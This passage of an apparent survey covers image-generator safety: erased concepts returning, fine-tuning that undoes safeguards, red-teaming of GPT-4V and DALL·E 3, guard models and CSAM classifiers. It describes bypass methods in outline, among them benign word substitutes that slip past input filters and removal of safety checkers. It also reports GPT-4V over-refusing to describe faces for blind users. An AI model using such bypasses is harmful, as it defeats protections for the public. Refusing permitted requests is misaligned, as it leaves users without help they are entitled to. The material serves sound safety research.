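SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 of the 22 lost points without producing more unsafe pictures, but remained 14 points less accurate than the original. Its gain on NSFWCaps was large partly because the team built that test using only pairs whose safe and unsafe captions were close in meaning, which suits a method that looks for the closest safe caption. On ViSU, where the pairs are less closely matched, the score rose from 14.5% to 27.9%.

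### How often erased concepts return

Developers usually test erasure with a fixed list of prompts, but *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that such lists can make erasure look more robust than it is. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that erasure works reliably for basic prompts, but that erased concepts often return under other kinds of input, more than 90% of the time in the hardest setting. Concepts can also return without a determined attacker. According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a prompt that gave a safe picture in one test can produce the erased concept when the model starts from different random noise. A developer who tests each prompt only once can easily miss this.

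One explanation is that erasure methods change the model in different ways. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer the model away from a concept it can still generate from those that remove its ability to generate the concept. Both kinds can produce the same results in an ordinary test.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts by giving each erased model some of the internal signals that the original model produces for the concept. They did not change the prompt or the weights. Bicycles returned in 81% to 100% of the test pictures, depending on the method, and nudity in 48% to 77%. Random signals of the same size rarely had any effect. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters hardly returned. Van Gogh's style appeared in at most 15% of pictures and Monet's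 in none.

Each of these figures is the better result from two versions of the test, so they are biased towards showing recovery. The signals also came from the original model, and the erased model may have relied on them to draw the concept rather than on anything it had kept. But the experiment does show that the erased models could still draw a concept that they did not produce from a text prompt.

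Fine-tuning an open model on harmless data can also undo its safeguards. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained image generators on such data, as a company might when adapting one to its own style. Many began to produce harmful images again but still followed prompts well and produced good images, so their owners would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Models that were robust at first usually kept more of their safety when the team trained only a small set of added weights. The team found the same kind of failure in newer open generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

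### Whether filtering lasts longer than erasure

A model that never saw a concept should be harder to train to produce it than one that learned the concept and then had it suppressed. The direct evidence is mixed. *UNO* (2025) compares small image generators that had unlearned part of their data with others retrained from scratch without it. Both then received the same brief training on the missing material. The unlearned models picked up less of it than the retrained ones when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were photographs of faces. None of the studies described here ran this comparison on a model the size of Stable Diffusion, partly because retraining costs so much.

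Creţu and colleagues offer a way to judge whether either approach is good enough. A model is secure against a given attacker if

t₁ + t₂Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ the time to make and check one picture, Q the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success, and t_max a long period, such as 20 years. Users of a closed model usually cannot alter it, so t₁ is zero and the safeguard has to make Q very large. For an open-weight model, t₁ itself would have to be comparable to the effort of training from scratch. Their own experiments found nothing close to that, even with a perfect filter.

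Filtering therefore does not reliably last longer than erasure once other people can train the model. Friedrich and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the benefit of filtering. Filtering still works better than erasure against people who only write prompts, because it leaves less unwanted content in the model for an unusual prompt to bring out.

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Pristine Models*. They train a generator on all the data but try to confine the unsafe concepts to a separate branch of the network, which the developer can detach. A language model splits each unsafe caption in two. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" for the unsafe branch and "A dark object resting on sand" for a shared branch. The shared branch can then learn about lighting, materials and settings from pictures that a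 filter would have discarded.

To test this, they treated 131 ImageNet classes of dogs and related animals as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. For the newer of two model designs, the table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested class.

| Training | Safe classes | Unsafe classes |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 83% | 56% |
| Safe data only | 79% | 0% |
| All data, unsafe branch detached | 91% | 0% |
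| Unlearning after training | 86% | 0% |

With the older design, the three models without unlearning scored between 80% and 82% on safe classes, so the gain in quality depends on the architecture. If a developer deletes the branch before release, users don't receive it, but further training could probably still teach the model the missing concepts, as it can after filtering.

### The dispute over open weights

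*DiffGuard* (2024) summarises the usual case for open models as wider access to the technology, community development, and transparency. Stable Diffusion's history strongly supports the argument for transparency. Rando and colleagues found the gaps in the safety checker by examining its code, and Shi and colleagues needed a model's internal signals to show that erasure was incomplete. Outsiders cannot do either with a closed generator. Rando and colleagues criticised OpenAI for describing DALL·E's filter only in outline, which left the public unable to tell what it blocked.

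The case against open weights is that a release is permanent and users can bypass its safeguards. Every safeguard described above fails against someone willing to remove software, replace a component or train the model further. According to Creţu and colleagues, the first generation of Stable Diffusion is popular with people who make AI-generated CSAM.

Part of this disagreement is about timing. Rando and colleagues support open documentation but recommend staged releases, in which researchers study a model before the public receives it. Stability AI planned such a stage, but it lasted 12 days, and the researchers' version included the safety checker for only the last three. A longer trial would have given outsiders time to report that the checker ignored violence while the developers could still act on the report. It would not have made the checker harder to remove, so the decision to release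 has to depend on what the model can do without its safeguards.

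## DALL·E 3 and GPT-4V: red-teaming before release

Stability AI gave outside researchers 12 days with Stable Diffusion before it permanently released the weights. OpenAI took longer with GPT-4V. It finished training the model in 2022, gave the first outsiders access in March 2023 and prepared a wide release that September. DALL·E 3 followed in October. OpenAI published an account of its tests of each model, including faults it found and changes it made in response.

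### How a red-team exercise runs

In red-teaming, as Bordes and colleagues describe it, the developer first defines what counts as a failure, such as revealing private information, and testers then try to cause it. Without that definition, nobody can tell later whether a fix worked.

Developers should choose testers according to the risks being tested. For GPT-4V, OpenAI recruited outside experts and grouped their findings into six areas: scientific skill, medical advice, stereotypes, disinformation, hateful content and weaknesses specific to images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that medically trained testers posed both as patients and as professionals. They found that the model could read the same scan correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another, and could confuse the patient's left and right sides. A tester without medical training would probably have missed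 the confusion of sides, because scans by convention show the patient facing the viewer.

Testers need early versions of the model, while the developer still has time to change it. For GPT-4o, a later model, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers, starting with early checkpoints, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. Testers also need to record the exact prompt, any image, the output, the model version and the interface. DALL·E 3's testers, for example, used both ChatGPT and the API, where the same prompt could give different results because the safeguards differed.

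The developer then turns individual findings into a repeatable test, usually a set of similar prompts with automatic scoring, and runs it again after changing the data, the weights or a filter. The repeat test should include prompts that were not used to make the change, because a model can learn to refuse the training examples and still answer the same requests when they are reworded, as the experiments with VLGuard showed.

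Experts can test whether a model is able to identify a stranger, but measuring how often people ask it to requires logs from ordinary users. More than a thousand people had early access to GPT-4V over three months, and OpenAI sampled their requests from July and August 2023. In a fifth of the sampled prompts, users wanted a general explanation or description of a picture, with questions such as "who is this?"

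### GPT-4V: findings and refusals

Early versions of GPT-4V readily drew conclusions about people that the picture did not support. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a photograph, the model wrote about her body weight. When testers asked it to choose between options and explain its choice, it often produced stereotypes. It also handled hateful material inconsistently, refusing to write about well-known hate groups but sometimes praising obscure ones. Image order affected its answer to a harmless question about which US state to move to based on two flags, with the model favouring whichever flag came first.

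OpenAI responded with more training. To cover requests that are harmful only when words and picture combine, it started from harmful text prompts it already had. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each prompt, and the team replaced each phrase with a picture from the web with the same meaning. Human reviewers removed poor examples. To address unsupported conclusions about people, the team trained on examples that the red-teamers had collected. OpenAI also added a program outside the model that reads any text in an uploaded picture and passes it to the classifier that checks written prompts.

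After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for unsupported conclusions about people. It refused to identify people more than 98% of the time. OpenAI had also converted a set of known text attacks into screenshots, and the model and its refusal system together refused all of them, which met the target.

The wording of the refusals improved less. OpenAI wanted them to be concise. The share that met this standard rose from 44.4% before the training to 72.2% after it for illicit advice, and from 7.5% to 50% for unsupported conclusions. OpenAI does not give the size of these tests, but all three percentages for illicit advice would fit a set of 36 requests, in which case one answer would change the result by almost 3 points.

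These tests covered only requests that the model should refuse, so they could not show whether it also refused reasonable ones. Blind users provided evidence of such over-refusal. The organisation Be My Eyes tried GPT-4V as a tool for describing photographs, first with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and later with 16,000, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, which a sighted person can get by looking. OpenAI began designing an exception that would let the tool describe people without naming them. Experts looking for harmful answers would have had little reason to report such refusals as faults.

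### DALL·E 3: public figures nobody asked for

OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small number of users in ChatGPT and on the chat platform Discord. In more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, or just under 2.6% of the total. Some users got these images without naming anyone, because a prompt for "a famous pop-star" could produce an image of a real pop star.

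ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts did not solve this. In one case it replaced the name LeBron James with "a professional basketball player", but the generator could still draw a famous face from such a description. A name filter cannot catch the rewritten prompt because it contains no name. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that checks finished pictures for public figures, along with more refusals and a longer list of blocked names.

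OpenAI retested how often the system produced images of public figures, using two sets of prompts. GPT-4 wrote the first set, 500 prompts requesting public figures, and the share of images that showed one fell from 2.5% with the early version to zero with the release version. If each prompt produced one image, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The second set was 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did, but OpenAI does not report the early version's rate on this set. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these prompts and the image system blocked another 29%, so most produced no image. Some of the blocked requests may have been harmless, but the test did not count them separately.

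Red-teamers also found that harmless words could replace blocked ones and still produce the same sexual or violent picture. Input filters are weak against this, so OpenAI relied more on checking the output. When the output classifier flags an image as sexual, the system resubmits the prompt and uses the classifier to steer the generator away from sexual content as it removes noise from the image. The user may then get an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. On prompts chosen because they tended to produce suggestive pictures by accident, the release version produced such pictures 0.7% of the time.

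Testers asked DALL·E 3 for diagrams related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and judged the risk minimal, partly because the diagrams were scientifically wrong. That conclusion applied to the 2023 model, and a more accurate one would need a new test.

### Retraining the output classifier

The output classifier consisted of a CLIP image encoder, whose weights OpenAI left unchanged, and a small network that converted CLIP's vector into a safety score. OpenAI at first labelled the training images by running a text classifier on the prompts that produced them. Many labels were wrong because an unsafe prompt can produce a safe image.

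To correct the labels, the team used a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be sexual. Its yes-or-no classifications were not reliable enough, so the team ranked the pictures by score, checked 1,024 by hand and used the results to choose a better threshold.

The classifier still had trouble with pictures that were mostly harmless but contained a small offensive region. The team collected 100,000 sexual and 100,000 harmless pictures and selected those whose labels were most certain. It then pasted a sexual picture over a random area covering a fifth of each harmless picture. A classifier trained on these alone could have learned to flag any picture with a pasted rectangle. The team therefore made a second copy of each harmless picture, pasted another harmless picture into the same place, and labelled the result safe, so that the two copies could be told apart only by what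 the rectangle showed.

The last change was to how the classifier was used, not how it was trained. It had scored only a square from the centre of each image, missing the ends of wide or tall ones. OpenAI had it score three squares instead (left, centre and right, or top, centre and bottom) and kept the highest score.

The table shows the effect of each change when added to those above it. The hard set contains 64 sexual pictures, many with small offensive regions. The false positive rate comes from a separate test set.

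| Change | Hard set: pictures caught | Early users' pictures: recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1 of 64 (1.6%) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Corrected labels | 24 (37.5%) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More data with corrected labels | 31 (48.4%) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste pictures | 41 (64.1%) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three squares | 50 (78.1%) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

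Correcting the labels and adding more such data accounted for 24 of the 49 extra pictures caught, more than the cut-and-paste pictures (10) and the three squares (9) combined. The order of the changes also mattered, as scoring three squares with the original classifier caught only one extra picture. Scoring more of a picture does not help if the classifier cannot recognise a small offensive region.

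The false positive rate fell by more than half while recall on the same test set stayed at about 88%, so OpenAI did not get this improvement simply by lowering the threshold. The classifier still missed 14 of the 64 hard pictures. OpenAI reported results for every change on the same small set, and if it also used that set to choose between changes, the final figure may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

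### A shared set of red-team questions

The prompts from OpenAI's exercises are mostly private, so other developers cannot run them. *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced RTVLM, a set of 5,200 examples that anyone can use. Each example has a picture, a question, a label for whether the model should answer, and in most cases a reference answer. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that other safety tests for vision-language models contain only pictures and text, without RTVLM's labels and reference answers.

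Its ten subtasks test whether a model is faithful to the facts, protects privacy, avoids harmful answers and treats people equally. Li and colleagues tested nine open models and GPT-4V. The table gives the scores out of 10 for GPT-4V and the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

| Subtask | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a false suggestion | 8.52 | 9.28 |
| Picture that suggests a wrong answer | 4.54 | 6.06 |
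| Right and wrong flags together, right one first | 6.27 | 7.28 |
| The same, wrong one first | 5.83 | 7.23 |
| Personal questions about celebrities and strangers | 4.38 | 7.04 |
| Politically sensitive pictures | 6.03 | 7.32 |
| Racially sensitive pictures | 7.03 | 7.64 |
| Tests that websites use to exclude bots (CAPTCHAs) | 7.07 | 9.95 |
| Harmful instructions inside a picture | 7.14 | 9.59 |
| Short résumés for people of different race and gender | 7.06 | 7.80 |
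| Average | 6.39 | 7.92 |

The open models averaged between 4.08 and 6.55. Most handled misleading text well but did much worse with misleading pictures. A version of LLaVA trained further on human feedback averaged 5.37, less than the ordinary version, so general training to please users did not prepare it for these questions.

GPT-4V also judged nine of the subtasks, so it scored its own answers. As a check, two people scored a sample of 100 examples. They also ranked GPT-4V first, but put it only 0.83 points above LLaVA-1.5-7B, while GPT-4V had put itself 1.94 points above on the same sample. The ranking therefore seems sound, but the table probably overstates the gap between the two models.

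Li and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,600 of the questions, with answers written by GPT-4V. The training took about half an hour on one processor and raised the model's score on the 100-example sample from 6.27 to 6.88. Its score on a general test of visual ability also rose, from 64.3 to 66.8. The safety gain is modest. It is also hard to interpret because GPT-4V both wrote the training answers and scored the results, so the model may have learned partly to write in a style that GPT-4V scores highly.

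### Testing image inputs in 2026

OpenAI now runs a fixed test of this kind on each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a set of forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, which OpenAI introduced earlier for ChatGPT Agent. The score is the share of responses that a grader considers safe. GPT-6 Astra generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

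Earlier models had already scored near the maximum. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations* lists scores for GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5 on hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. All 24 scores are between 93.5% and 100%. OpenAI has replaced its older text tests with harder ones, but the GPT-6 card still uses the older set for pictures. The card also doesn't say how many requests combine a picture and text that are each harmless on their own, the cases in which Palaskar and colleagues found models weakest. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of how models handle difficult pictures.

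OpenAI's tests with written prompts have changed more. Other models, including one called GPT-Red, now write many of the attacks. In one test, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, to check whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks. In another, the attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

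This is a much stricter standard than an average, because a model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. OpenAI also repeats attacks from earlier rounds on each new model to catch any faults that have returned after being fixed.

### The faults that testers do not find

In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI describes red-teaming as an exploration of capabilities that could change the risks, and says it is not meant to be a comprehensive assessment of all possible risks or of whether the safeguards have dealt with them.

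The harms that red-teaming uncovers depend on who takes part. GPT-4V could explain the history of the Templar cross but did not identify its modern use by hate groups in the US, and only a tester who knew both meanings could have noticed the omission. The GPT-4V system card thanks 25 people by name and the DALL·E 3 system card thanks 16, with seven people on both lists. Returning testers know what to look for, but they are also likely to overlook the same things again. Automated attacks can cover far more prompts than people can, but they too are limited to the kinds of harm that someone has defined.

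A list of faults also doesn't show what share of the total the testers found. If they report 40 faults and the developer repairs them all, that could be nearly all of the faults or only a small part. A method ecologists use to count animals could help estimate the total. Suppose two teams test a model separately, one finding 20 faults and the other 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 faults, or 60%. If it found 60% of all faults, the total is 30/0.6 = 50. Together the teams found 38, so about 12 remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because a fault that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other as well, but it would still be more informative than a list of examples. Neither of the 2023 system cards reports a count of faults or an overlap between teams.

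OpenAI added a similar warning to the GPT-6 Astra card a few days after publishing it. OpenAI said that its tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions do not establish reliability across settings, even when it observed no failures.

### Testing for CSAM without producing it

Developers cannot use ordinary red-teaming to test a model for CSAM. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) explain that in the US and several other jurisdictions, even attempting to generate it is illegal, whatever the tester's purpose. A developer can therefore test whether its filters stop such requests, but cannot lawfully find out what the model would generate without them.

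Reports of AI-generated CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an MIT article by Zewe, gives a total of more than 1.5 million for 2025. That total may include Amazon's many reports of known images in its training data, so it does not reliably measure how much material people generated.

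In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal exception that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child safety organisations to test whether models can produce this material. It proposed the exception as an amendment to a bill that has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The exception would cover only authorised testers, so a developer cannot begin testing just because the Act has passed. It also would not protect testers under US law.

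Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and the child safety group Thorn found a way to test adapters without generating any images. Adapters are small files that specialise an open image generator in a subject or style. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two narrow matrices that contain far fewer numbers than W. Adapters are easy to share, and offenders have made some that target particular children. Platforms that host adapters have had to rely on uploaders' descriptions and users' complaints.

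The auditor loads an adapter into its generator and feeds in random noise, with no prompt. At each step of noise removal, the auditor records the vector H that a chosen middle layer produces, and then takes the average over m samples of noise ν and T steps:

Φ = (1/mT) Σ_j Σ_t H_t(ν_j)

A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose purpose is known, predicts the adapter's purpose from Φ. The method works because adapters trained on similar material change the generator's internal response in similar ways, even when the input is noise. The auditor never turns the result into a picture.

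The team tested the method on 126 adapters specialised for CSAM and about a thousand ordinary and adult adapters from the sharing site CivitAI. The CSAM adapters stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The classifier caught all 126, of which 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX, a newer generator. Zewe describes this as 100 percent accuracy, but it is recall. The samples are also small, and catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true recall as low as 85%.

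The classifier also produced false positives. It flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models, but 4.2% of those for FLUX and 1.9% of FLUX's adult adapters. Some of the flagged adult adapters may really have been trained on abuse images. Because of computing and security limits, the FLUX test used 4 noise samples instead of 512, and the smaller number may have made it less precise. CivitAI's users train hundreds of thousands of adapters a month, and at a false positive rate of 1%, every 100,000 harmless adapters would produce 1,000 false positives. Reviewers could not check these by generating pictures, so a platform would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

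The team found that a classifier based directly on the adapter's weights, though simpler, relied partly on how large the changes to the weights were. They measured both methods on adult adapters by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When they altered only the size of the changes, the weight-based method's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the noise-based method's score rose from 0.924 to 0.943. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes a weight-based method that should avoid this weakness because it uses only the main direction of each change, which does not depend on the change's size. The method also does not require running the generator.

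Neither method can determine whether a new general-purpose generator can produce CSAM, which is the question OpenAI faced with DALL·E 3. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only for adapters trained directly on the material, and left base models and combinations of harmless adapters to later work. Developers without legal authorisation still have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the experiments by Creţu and colleagues that used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM.

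## LlavaGuard and OpenAI's CSAM classifier: filters that others can use

OpenAI retrained DALL·E 3's output classifier to protect its own service. Smaller developers, and platforms that only host other people's pictures, need filters they can adopt. Two free ones are LlavaGuard and OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LlavaGuard, which researchers in Germany released in 2024, is an open-weight model that checks pictures against any written policy the user supplies. OpenAI's classifier, released in November 2026, detects only CSAM, and only organisations that OpenAI has approved can use it.

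### How a guard model judges a picture

Most older image filters, such as Stable Diffusion's built-in checker, score a picture against fixed concepts. A guard model is a vision-language model fine-tuned to check a picture against a written policy, both of which it takes as input. It outputs a verdict that other software can process.

*LLAVAGUARD* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents a default policy with nine categories: hate and harassment, violence and cruelty, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. For each category, the policy lists what a picture should not show and what it can show. Without the list of permitted content, a model might reject all nudity, including medical or educational pictures.

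LlavaGuard rates a picture as safe or unsafe, names the category that best describes it, and gives a reason. A picture can belong to a category and still be safe, for example a harmless photograph of a rifle.

Users change the rules by editing the prompt. Helff and colleagues give the example of cannabis, which is legal in only some countries. The table shows how the verdict should change for an imaginary photograph of cannabis on a shop counter.

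| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Pictures should not show drugs on sale | Pictures can show anything in the category "weapons or substance abuse" |
| Rating | Unsafe | Safe |
| Category | Weapons or substance abuse | Weapons or substance abuse |
| Reason | The picture shows a drug on sale, which the policy forbids | The picture shows a drug on sale, which the policy allows |

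With a conventional classifier, this change would require new labels and more training. But Policy B also allows every picture of a weapon, while a careful user would allow only cannabis. Helff and colleagues trained and tested LlavaGuard on exemptions for whole categories, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well it follows finer distinctions like this one.

### Teaching a model to follow the policy

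Ordinary vision-language models are poor at this task. LLaVA-OneVision, the model the team started from, described pictures well but gave much the same verdict whatever policy it was given.

The team took training pictures from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a research collection that contains many violent and hateful images but almost no sexual ones. They added pictures from Google and Bing searches until every category had at least 100. People then labelled each picture with a category and one of four severity levels.

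To make the model use the policy, the team altered the policy for some examples. In some of these, they exempted the category that an unsafe picture violated and changed the correct rating to safe. In others, they exempted up to three unrelated categories and left the rating as unsafe. Without this second kind, the model could have learned to pass any picture if the policy contained any exemption. A language model wrote the reasons, guided by the correct rating, category and rule.

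The finished dataset has 5,466 examples, of which 824 are for testing. The team trained two models on it, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller one takes 0.075 seconds per picture on a single A100 processor. At that speed, one processor could label a million pictures in about 21 hours but would need 14 years to label all of LAION-5B.

### Accuracy against other guards

Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard and several alternatives on their test pictures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe pictures flagged and the share of safe pictures passed, so a model that gives every picture the same rating scores 50%. The last column, calculated from a combined score in the paper, is the share of pictures that a model correctly passed after the policy exempted the category they had violated.

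| Model | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correct after exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 91.4% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 89% |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 81.1% | 72.9% | 82% |
| ImageGuard | 83.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 17% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 45.2% | 47.5% | 66.9% | 55% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.2% | 75.0% | 60.8% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (Meta) | 0.6% | 100% | 50.3% | 100% |

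A high figure in the last column doesn't by itself show that a guard follows the policy. Meta's guard scores 100% there because it rates almost every picture safe under any policy. ImageGuard, another open guard, passes 17% of the exempted pictures and misses the same share of unsafe pictures under the normal policy, so changing the policy seems to have had no effect on it. LlavaGuard-7B flags 91% of unsafe pictures and passes 89% of exempted ones, so it does respond to the policy.

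The test favours LlavaGuard, because the same team collected and labelled its training and test pictures under the same default policy. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations between people and chatbots, not pictures on their own. The figures for OpenAI's moderation service imply that about one in five of its test pictures was unsafe, compared with more than two in five for LlavaGuard, so its precision is not comparable. The comparison does not include Llama Guard 4, which Meta has since released, or ShieldGemma 2, an open image guard from Google.

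*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that LlavaGuard's dataset is too small and that training with one question per picture makes a model worse at understanding images and following policies. The paper's own guard, SafeVision, takes its policy from the prompt, as LlavaGuard does. Users can ask it for a label alone, which is faster, or for a label with an explanation. Its training penalizes errors in the verdict more than errors in the description of the picture.

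For training data, Xu and colleagues searched LAION-400M with a classifier and kept a picture only if four vision-language models all agreed on its category. They wrote six question-and-answer pairs for each picture. SafeVision was 92.0% accurate on test pictures from this dataset, 8.6% above GPT-4o. That test leaves out pictures the four models disagreed on, which are probably the hardest. The team also used one of the four models as a starting point for SafeVision. A second test avoids both problems because people labelled all 2,863 pictures. SafeVision scored 91.3% on it, 15.5% above GPT-4o.

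These results suggest that a small guard model trained for the task can outperform a large general model and run much faster. SafeVision is more than 16 times as fast as GPT-4o. The results don't show whether SafeVision is better than LlavaGuard, because the two teams used different pictures, categories and measures of accuracy.

### Labelling datasets and checking generators

To show how LlavaGuard could audit a dataset, Helff and colleagues ran it on the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet. It assigned 105,000 of them to one of the nine categories but rated only about 20,000, or 1.5% of the dataset, as unsafe. In the weapons and drugs category, it rated 11,000 of 36,000 pictures unsafe. An older classifier had flagged more than 40,000 ImageNet pictures, partly because it could not tell harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. The audit also found misleading labels, such as "bath tub"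 on a picture that mainly showed a naked person.

On its own test set, LlavaGuard-7B wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe pictures. The same error rate on ImageNet would have produced some 130,000 false alarms, several times the total number of ImageNet pictures it flagged. Its false positive rate must therefore be much lower on everyday photographs than on pictures chosen to be close to the forbidden categories. To know how many false alarms a guard will raise, a developer has to test it on the pictures it will screen.

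In the second demonstration, the team used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 11,000 pictures from 1,100 prompts designed to get past input filters. LlavaGuard rated 20% of the pictures unsafe. A service that used LlavaGuard as an output filter would withhold those pictures.

People who reviewed a sample of verdicts from both kinds of use agreed with 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the reasons. The reasons help a reviewer see which rule the model applied. But no person wrote or corrected the reasons it trained on, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the rating is right. LlavaGuard will apply whatever policy it is given, even a harmful one, and Helff and colleagues warn that others could use it to collect unsafe pictures or to suppress material from marginalised groups.

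### A classifier for one crime

A flexible policy is less useful for CSAM, which is illegal in most countries regardless of a platform's rules. Platforms can use hash matching to find known abuse images, and classifiers to find new ones that are not on any hash list, including AI-generated images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes an earlier system that combined hash matching with a classifier from the child safety group Thorn. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends Thorn's products and Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images and videos by how urgently someone should review them. Unlike ShieldGemma 2, the API is a hosted service.

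Developers have two ways to build a CSAM classifier, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. They can combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal images but misses abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. They can also train the classifier on real abuse images, which can catch those cases but requires legal access to the material.

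OpenAI trained its CSAM classifier on real images through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

The classifier gives each image a score for how likely it is to show abuse, and a separate signal for whether the image may be AI-generated. Reviewers can use that signal to decide which images to examine first, since a photograph may show a child who is still in danger.

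OpenAI did not release the weights of its CSAM classifier. Approved organisations use it through OpenAI's API. Restricting access makes it harder for offenders to test which images the classifier would miss. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST makes free safety software, including Coop, which does both and connects to the classifier.

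### Which children the classifier misses

The model card for OpenAI's CSAM classifier (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the classifier works and how well it performs. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card separates offline evaluation, on a fixed set of images with known labels, from online evaluation, on images that people uploaded to a working service.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that in offline results, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged as showing children in other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed 38.7% of the images in the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% in the others. If the test images resemble those in circulation, an abuse image of a Black child is two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected as one of a child in another group.

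Rodriguez and colleagues say that OpenAI should investigate the causes and show improvement. Too few suitable training images could be one cause, and OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data. Race is also hard to label, because US racial categories do not correspond to measurable physical features.

ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Good results on still images might therefore not carry over to services that generate or host video.

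Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the card despite these results. Platforms have relied on a few classifiers whose suppliers publish almost nothing about their errors, so nobody knows whether the others work better or worse for Black children. Suppliers withhold this information partly because they fear criticism and legal liability. With published error rates, a platform can choose a threshold and plan how many reviewers it needs. Rodriguez's co-author Camille François works at ROOST, OpenAI's launch partner, so the group's praise is not wholly independent. But they also highlight the demographic gap, and their argument that other suppliers should publish the same figures would hold even if OpenAI's classifier were poor.

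A fair comparison would need someone other than the suppliers to run all the classifiers on the same images. OpenAI calls for such a test in its card, and ROOST has begun researching the accuracy of existing tools. This work is slow because few organisations may legally hold the images.

### The 48% cut in review

In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. Both figures describe the same result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

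The ratio doesn't give the precision itself, which could have risen from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 80%. The images came from ChatGPT (AiSeek, *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%*, 2026), so other services may see a different reduction.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and their results measure different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new CSAM, which is precision at a strict threshold. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall on one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that figure also depends on the company's rules for banning users.

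### When harmful images are rare

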